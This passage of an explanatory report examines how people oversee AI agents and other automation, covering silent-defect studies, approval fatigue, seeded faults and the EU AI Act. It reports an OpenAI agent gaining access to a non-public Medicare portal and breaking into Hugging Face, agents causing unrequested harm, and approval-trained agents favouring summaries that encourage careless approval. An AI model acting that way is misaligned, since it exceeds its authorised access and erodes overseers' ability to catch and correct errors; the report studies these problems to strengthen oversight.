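Participants fixed more defects in the second round (18 of 35) than in the first (10 of 36). They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Some participants had also become suspicious, and one said the first results suggested there might be a trap in the questions. Ordinary users don't get such results when their agent makes a silent error.

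### Time, gaze and pulse

Participants wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded their pulse and breathing. Time on task distinguished success from failure much better than these signals, which software might one day have used to warn people about poor checking if the signals had revealed it. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they did not. They also spent more of that time without typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

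Across all participants, the eyes settled on new points less often in successful tasks than in failed ones. This pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other. The watch's measurements did not reliably differ between successes and failures, and mostly reflected participants calming down over the session.

People who found a defect took longer partly because they then had to repair the code and test it again. The researchers would need to know how long people spent before finding the defect to tell how well a slow review predicts a good one. Time was also a poor predictor of success across tasks. People fixed the billing defect most often, even though that task took the least time on average (6.1 minutes, compared with 8.7 for the conflicts task).

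Ratings of thoroughness have a similar weakness. People rated themselves as more thorough on the defects they caught, but they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding a defect would itself have made them feel thorough.

### After a visible failure

When a silent defect came directly after a visible one, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When a correctly completed task came between them, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that one success restores their trust.

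The evidence for this is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and fixing 1 of 11 defects is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 40%. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the extra care had just worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. The correct task might have made people less careful than they were at the start, but chance is at least as likely.

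The paper's counts also disagree by one. It reports that participants fixed 14 of the 35 silent defects that came after a visible failure (40%), but the successes in the two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate becomes 2 in 11, and the difference between the groups is no longer significant in a simple test that treats every task as independent (p is about 0.14).

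The main result is more reliable, since it rests on all 71 tasks, but the 39% detection rate depends on the defects used, and a different set could have produced 10% or 70%. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, which is probably more than people expect from a good agent, and rarer defects should be harder to catch. On the other hand, some participants said they would have checked more if the work had mattered. The results also don't include how often people suspected correct code, so it is unclear how much of the problem was reluctance to report a fault.

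### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Dissanayake's participants varied in skill when they arrived. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to AI. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people will gradually lose skill as they work with agents.

They argue that good oversight needs expertise, critical judgement and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing. People who delegate more get less practice in using or maintaining these, so they catch fewer errors. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may train agents on users' approvals. If they do, a tired user's quick approval counts as a success, and the training favours confident summaries that are easy to skim, which encourage more quick approvals.

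| Claim | Evidence they cite | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| People take shortcuts when they check AI output | Users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced developers took passing tests as proof of correct code | Shown in several settings |
| Using AI weakens the abilities that oversight needs | Users' own accounts, research on other kinds of automation, and early brain recordings from people writing essays with AI | Partly shown |
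| Overseeing agents weakens these abilities over time | Mostly the same evidence, with some developers' accounts | Inferred |
| Training on approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Research on models that flatter their users | Inferred, and they call the loop "potential" |

The brain recordings showed weaker connectivity in people who used a language model to write. The model could have been doing some of the work, so this doesn't show that the writers had lost an ability.

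The evidence also doesn't separate the effects of overseeing from those of delegating. A programmer who stops writing code may get worse at it whether they review the agent's code carefully or never look at it. If delegating causes the loss of skill, careful review might slow it. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for months and test them without AI at the beginning and end. *Looks Fine to Me* supports the premise that skill matters, but its finding on experience with agents doesn't support the claim that such experience makes people worse.

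The training loop is more speculative. The GPT-4o update, which used users' ratings as a training signal, is a precedent for part of it, but nobody has yet shown the rest, in which tired supervisors make an agent harder to supervise.

One of the three opposing views that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and users will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The tools do differ in this way, but that doesn't show that people can't learn. Participants in Dissanayake's experiment improved in the second round, which suggests that people can learn something quickly when they see their mistakes.

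Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong or encourage unjustified trust, and that no interface can fully prevent fatigue in a long session. The failures in Dissanayake's experiment partly support their doubts, because participants could see all the code and most of those who failed never looked for the right thing.

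The third view is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight if those people prefer outputs that make them less sceptical. This is a good answer for present agents, but it doesn't settle how much oversight a far more reliable agent would need.

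### Approving by habit

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. These requests are meant to let the user stop a mistake, but frequent requests cause the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who did not. This may be because heavier users hear about more incidents, but knowing about the danger evidently wasn't enough to make developers careful.

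Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. This figure alone does not prove carelessness, because if one command in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back sometimes, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it contains an error.

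Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

These testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than developers protecting their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Even so, the testers could read the danger in the request, so a silent error should be harder to catch.

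Approval requests are often hard to judge even for an attentive user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. The paper examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and linked 105 to the user's review. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. The reports leave out sessions that went well, so they cannot show how risky automatic approval is.

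Software that learns from past approvals could make the problem worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. An agent that treated those approvals as a sign of trust would ask for approval even less often.

### Do fewer approvals mean less oversight?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. A turn here is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops.

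| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude needed no approvals | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | about 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder emphasized instead that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91% of turns still ran without interruption.

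The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of better oversight. A user who approves every step can stop Claude by refusing a request, but one who has turned approvals off can only interrupt, so the rate would probably rise even if both kinds of user were equally watchful. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help. Most of these reasons involve something the user could already see. The data don't measure how many silent errors either group missed.

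Users who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early, so experience may not explain the whole change. In Anthropic's wider data, humans were involved in some way in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

Fewer approvals could still improve oversight if people used the time well. Suppose a developer can give a session 20 minutes of careful attention. That is six seconds for each of 200 requests, or four minutes for each of five milestones. Four minutes might be enough to think of testing a refund. In *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred to check in at important milestones. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that pass review. But a milestone review comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

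Anthropic's August article reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. The users and tasks may have differed between the two groups, and an AI model graded the harm. Because the automated check replaced human approval, the comparison provides little evidence about removing approvals without a replacement. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) notes that an automated reviewer is often the only alternative on offer, and that users may have little control over it. If the reviewer misses something, the user gets no approval request that might prompt them to check.

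### From June to August

Sometimes neither the user nor the company that runs an agent notices its errors. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained access to public and non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics site, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's personal Medicare details.

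| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers it |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible, Services Australia |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to learn what had happened and nearly four more to tell the agency, according to the dates of the discovery and the email in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI has said it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings sooner.

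OpenAI found the June access while reviewing past activity for failures it had missed. It began the review after a highly visible failure in July, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Without that incident, the June access might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The Australian government's own systems had not detected the incident either. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a Russian account based on Reuters, says that a government task force will try to find out why. The eight-week delay may not be typical, because nobody can measure the delay for an incident that is still undiscovered.

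## What helps people notice and recover?

An organisation can plant faults and count how many its supervisors catch, although it cannot count the real failures that nobody has discovered. Some of the remedies below help people detect a failure, while others help only after they have noticed something wrong.

### Seeded faults

Airports plant fake threats among the bags that screeners check, using a technique called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Afterwards, the screener learns from a message that the picture was a test and whether they caught it.

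If a company plants 50 errors in an AI model's work and a reviewer catches 30, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 74%. To know the rate to within five percentage points, the company would have to plant about 370 errors, which takes a long time if planted errors are to stay rare. A reviewer who handles 20 cases a day, with an error planted in one of every 50, needs 125 working days to see the first 50 errors.

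The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors the reviewer missed. If the same reviewer caught 12 real errors, there were probably about 20 (12/0.6), so about eight went unnoticed. Using the two ends of the interval instead gives about four and 15 unnoticed errors. Software engineers have estimated undiscovered bugs this way since the 1970s. The method assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, so a company that plants obvious errors will overestimate how well its reviewers catch real ones.

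Planting faults in ordinary work gives a more realistic measure of how often people miss them than a separate test does. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a clinic's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same cases in a session where half had cancer.

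Seeding may also improve detection by making faults more common. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets. Most failed, but giving people a short burst of searches with frequent targets and feedback on their answers worked. They kept a better criterion for deciding whether a target was present when targets became rare again.

The earlier formula for the best criterion shows what this costs. Take 10,000 cases with ten real faults, and an ideal observer with a d′ of 2 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad and cannot tell planted faults from real ones:

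| | No planted faults | 200 planted faults added |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults caught, out of 10 | 0.07 | 1.8 |
| False alarms on sound cases | 0.04 | 17 |

The observer is more willing to report faults but no better at telling them from sound cases. Each extra real fault caught comes with about ten extra false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing a fault is much worse than raising a false alarm.

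It is much harder to show that seeding helps airport screeners find real weapons, because real weapons are so rare. In 2015, leaked results of covert tests at US airports showed that undercover agents got mock explosives or banned weapons past the checkpoint in 67 of 70 attempts, although seeded images were already in use. The tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers, so they are weak evidence about X-ray screening in particular, but they show that an airport can use seeded images and still perform terribly.

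Seeding may also inflate screeners' scores if they learn to recognise the artificial images. Screeners may mistake a real threat for another test and respond without urgency. A hospital that used seeding would have to keep planted results out of patients' records.

Anthropic's dangerous-command experiment was a form of seeding. The refusal rate was 13.6%, with a narrow interval of about 12% to 16% because more than 1,000 people took part. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment could not show which testers were careful.

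### Taking back control for a while

Automation can also hand the task back to the person at intervals. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this over three half-hour sessions in a flight simulation like those Parasuraman's group had used to study complacency. One group took over the engine gauges from the automation for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been monitoring badly took over. In the control groups, the automation ran throughout.

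During the first 40 minutes, every group detected few of the automation's failures. The two groups that then got manual control of the gauges for ten minutes detected significantly more afterward. Some of the second group's improvement could be chance, because its members took over only if they had scored badly, and people selected for a bad score tend to do better next time. That does not apply to the first group, where everyone took over.

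It is less clear why the break worked. Monitoring by hand may have refreshed people's picture of the gauges. But people also had to handle every malfunction themselves during the break, whereas the automation had fixed most of them before. Ten minutes of frequent faults resembles Wolfe's retraining burst and may have worked for the same reason. If so, manual control during a period with no faults would help less.

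Designers could also time the handover by monitoring the person. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, a review, describes systems that raise or lower the level of automation according to brain activity, and reports better performance in air traffic control tasks when such a system was switched on. These systems need a signal that tracks attention reliably, but the watches and eye trackers in *Looks Fine to Me* poorly distinguished careful reviewers from careless ones.

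People also have to practise the right skill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) then tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. An hour of hand flying with the map on would not improve either of those skills.

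Occasional unaided work did not obviously protect the skills of a group of Polish doctors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that began using AI to find growths in the bowel, where doctors still did some examinations without it. In unaided examinations, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

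### Showing uncertainty

If a system can estimate how likely it is to be wrong, it can display that estimate continuously so the supervisor can decide how closely to watch. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013), some drivers in a simulator saw a symbol whenever the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before a collision than drivers without the symbol, and they also trusted the car more.

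Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs*, found a similar benefit in 59 drivers. Drivers who could see the car's uncertainty took over faster when they had to, but spent more time looking away from the road. That is efficient as long as the display is right, but if it shows high confidence when the car is wrong, drivers who have learned to watch it are worse off than before.

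*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 studies, reports broadly encouraging results for displays that explain what automation is doing and why. But an uncertainty display helps only with failures that lower the system's confidence. For example, it would not reveal a change in the heart-sound model's mix of patients, because that change does not affect the model's confidence scores.

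### A second person

Having a second person check for faults is an old safeguard and, in theory, a strong one. If two reviewers work independently and each catches 60% of faults, together they will catch 84%, because the chance that both miss a fault is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared students working alone with two-person crews in a simple flight simulation. Their automated aid sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss the unreported problems and to follow the wrong instructions. Some participants had training about automation bias, which made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss unreported problems.

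The following year, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* that crews of professional airline pilots did no better at avoiding these errors. Neither training about the bias nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation had any effect.

Two things probably reduce the benefit of adding a second person. One is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when people share responsibility. If each reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 37% because they expect the other to catch errors, the pair catches about 60%, the same as one careful person. The other is that their errors are not independent. Crew members watching the same display see the same plausible but wrong reading, and if one has come to rely too much on an automated aid, the other probably has too. Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 crashed even though three pilots were in the cockpit.

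Pairs can still help with some tasks. *Always in (partner) action*, another flight-simulation study, found that pairs monitored the system and answered radio messages better than individuals did, especially when instructions kept their attention fixed on the main task. The study suggests that one partner watched the gauges while the other steered, and it recommends making both responsible for such tasks. A second reviewer therefore seems most useful when the first is busy with another task, or when the second reaches a judgement before seeing the first one's answer.

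### Breaking a fixed stare

Dehais's robot experiment is the clearest demonstration of a remedy for attentional narrowing. When a new screen interrupted the video for one second and explained the problem, nearly everyone let the robot go home. The difference from the ordinary screen would rarely arise by chance, even in groups of 11 and 12. But because the new screen combined the interruption with an explanation, we can't tell how much each contributed.

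In *Red Alert* (Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais, 2020), a faint screen flash helped air traffic controllers notice more notifications, and notice them sooner. The 22 controllers worked through two demanding scenarios. In one, an orange-red flash covered the whole screen for 0.3 seconds when a notification appeared. Nobody had told them what the flash meant. The half who guessed its purpose detected about 92% of the notifications, so a short explanation beforehand might have helped the others.

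Both methods work only if the machine can detect that something is wrong. The robot had detected its own low battery, and the controllers' software had a notification to deliver. If a system fails without detecting it, nothing will trigger the software to blank the screen. Removing a display can also be dangerous, because a car at 70 km/h covers 19 metres in a second.

Another approach would be to have the machine make fewer decisions, so that people have less to recover. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, used a simulated air traffic control task in which the automation sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. People resolved these missed conflicts faster when they had been working with a lower degree of automation. This result partly fills the gap in the 2014 meta-analysis on automation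 that fails without stopping.

### Training for surprise

Casner's pilots could carry out familiar procedures but were slow to recognise when to use them. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) tested whether less predictable practice would help. Twenty pilots practised handling control problems in a simulator of an aircraft type that was largely new to them. Ten were given varied and unpredictable problems, while the other ten knew what was coming. All twenty then faced a surprise in which they had to apply what they had learned to a new situation, and the pilots with unpredictable practice did better.

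The groups were small, and the test came too soon after the training to show how long the benefit lasts. The pilots had also practised related problems, and training for one kind of surprise may do little to prepare them for a completely different kind. Even so, the change costs almost nothing, because an airline already paying for simulator time can shuffle the scenarios.

Teaching pilots a routine for the moment of surprise has had mixed results. In 2020, Landman and colleagues tested a routine in which pilots calm themselves, observe the basic readings, outline the problem and then decide. Pilots who learned it made better decisions, but their immediate responses were worse, and some found it distracting while the aircraft needed attention. Immediate responses matter in emergencies such as a stall, where the pilot has to lower the nose first.

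None of this training helps someone who never notices the failure. The Royal Majesty's second officer did not notice the failure on his ship, so even excellent surprise training might not have helped him.

### A traffic light for AI advice

Making physicians answer before they saw an AI's advice did not help in Schlicker's experiment. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reports an experiment that attached a warning to the advice instead. The researchers randomly assigned 72 physicians to see ChatGPT's recommendations with or without the warning. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult the recommendations or ignore them. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

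The warning, which the researchers call a nudge, had two parts. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation. Three language models each gave it a score, and the average determined a colour. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a registry entry, names the models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and gives the rule:

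| Colour | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | Above that, but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The score gives credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so 7.6 points does not mean 7.6% more correct diagnoses.

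In the same group's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given erroneous advice scored about 14 points lower than those given sound advice. The nudge may therefore have recovered a useful part of the loss, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because the later trial mixed good and bad advice. If the nudge helped only in the three cases with errors, the benefit would be about 15 points in each of them.

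This is the most encouraging result so far for people using AI advice, but I would not assume it carries over to hospitals. The estimate is imprecise enough that the true benefit could be trivial. The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so we can't tell whether a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy helps without the traffic light.

The larger doubt concerns the errors, which the researchers inserted. Three capable models should be fairly good at spotting somebody else's planted mistake, but they could all approve a mistake that ChatGPT made by itself, because one of them was the same model that gave the advice and the other two may have learned from similar material. The light would then be orange or green, and the physician would have an extra reason to accept the mistake. A trial using errors that the model had actually made would settle this.

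The traffic light also operates mostly before the physician looks. It is in effect an alarm, and hospitals would have to monitor its false alarms and misses as they would with any other alarm.

The form of an explanation can also affect whether people follow wrong advice. In a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 101 radiologists diagnosed cases with help from a language model. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that they did best when the model explained its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong advice when the model gave a list of possible diagnoses, the format most familiar to doctors.

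### Who is best placed to notice a decline?

Most of these remedies are meant to help one person detect failures better. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for judging whether that person is worth having: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In their study, physicians working with the AI did no better than the AI alone when it was at its best, and did worse than physicians alone in every later block.

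Detecting a rise in errors from 4% to 10% takes 137 cases. A physician who reviews 20 AI-assisted cases a week would need about seven weeks to see that many, even if they learned the correct answer to every case and kept count of the errors. Fifty such physicians together see that many in a day, so a hospital that pools their results can detect the rise much sooner than any one of them could, however well trained or vigilant.

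Many US hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that daily alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the covid-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Anyone counting alerts would have seen that something had changed. At the University of Michigan, a committee that oversaw the hospital's AI switched the model off in April 2020.

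A count like that can't show whether the model was wrong, since covid patients were in fact very ill. A hospital needs correct diagnoses to find that out. Researchers at Michigan later compared the model's alerts with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. A physician on the ward would have known about a few of those misses.

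Pooling has its own blind spots, and the best place to look depends on the fault:

| Problem | Who can notice it most easily | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer about one patient | The physician | Can examine the patient and act at once |
| A fault at one hospital, such as a new microphone | The hospital | One physician sees too few cases, and the developer's average dilutes it |
| A worse version of the model everywhere | The developer | Knows when it changed the model and can compare hospitals |

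A monitoring system does not help a patient who receives a misleading result today. Someone also has to read its output, and Metro's software raised thousands of alarms a week about lost trains. Monitoring can still miss problems that users have noticed, as Anthropic's tests did.

Organisations can also make the reviewer's job more manageable. Mitchell and colleagues want companies that use AI agents to rotate their reviewers, preserve their professional skills and train them to recognise fatigue. They ask developers to add pauses at important decisions and to design interfaces that help people catch up with what an agent has done. These proposals are sensible and draw on research on other kinds of automation, but nobody has yet shown how many more agent errors people would catch with them.

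### What the EU AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act divides the work in a similar way between the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts its name to it, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The Act's strictest duties cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14). Collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life (Article 72). Report serious incidents (Article 73) |
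| Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. Monitor the system, tell the provider about problems, suspend use if it appears to pose a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to watch for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Overseers must also be able to interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation matters because the crews in the experiments gained little from working together.

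The Act covers what an overseer should be able to do more thoroughly than whether people can do it. It does not require providers to show that overseers catch any particular share of errors, which they could measure by seeding faults. Mitchell and colleagues criticize such rules in general on similar grounds. Training people to be aware of automation bias is also a weak remedy on its own, since it did not help Mosier's airline crews.

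The Act requires both providers and deployers to monitor AI systems, which is better suited to detecting gradual decline. Its deadlines for reporting incidents help less with silent failures, because a provider usually has 15 days to report a serious incident, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of a product already covered by EU safety law. The later date would normally apply to a diagnostic model that counts as a medical device.
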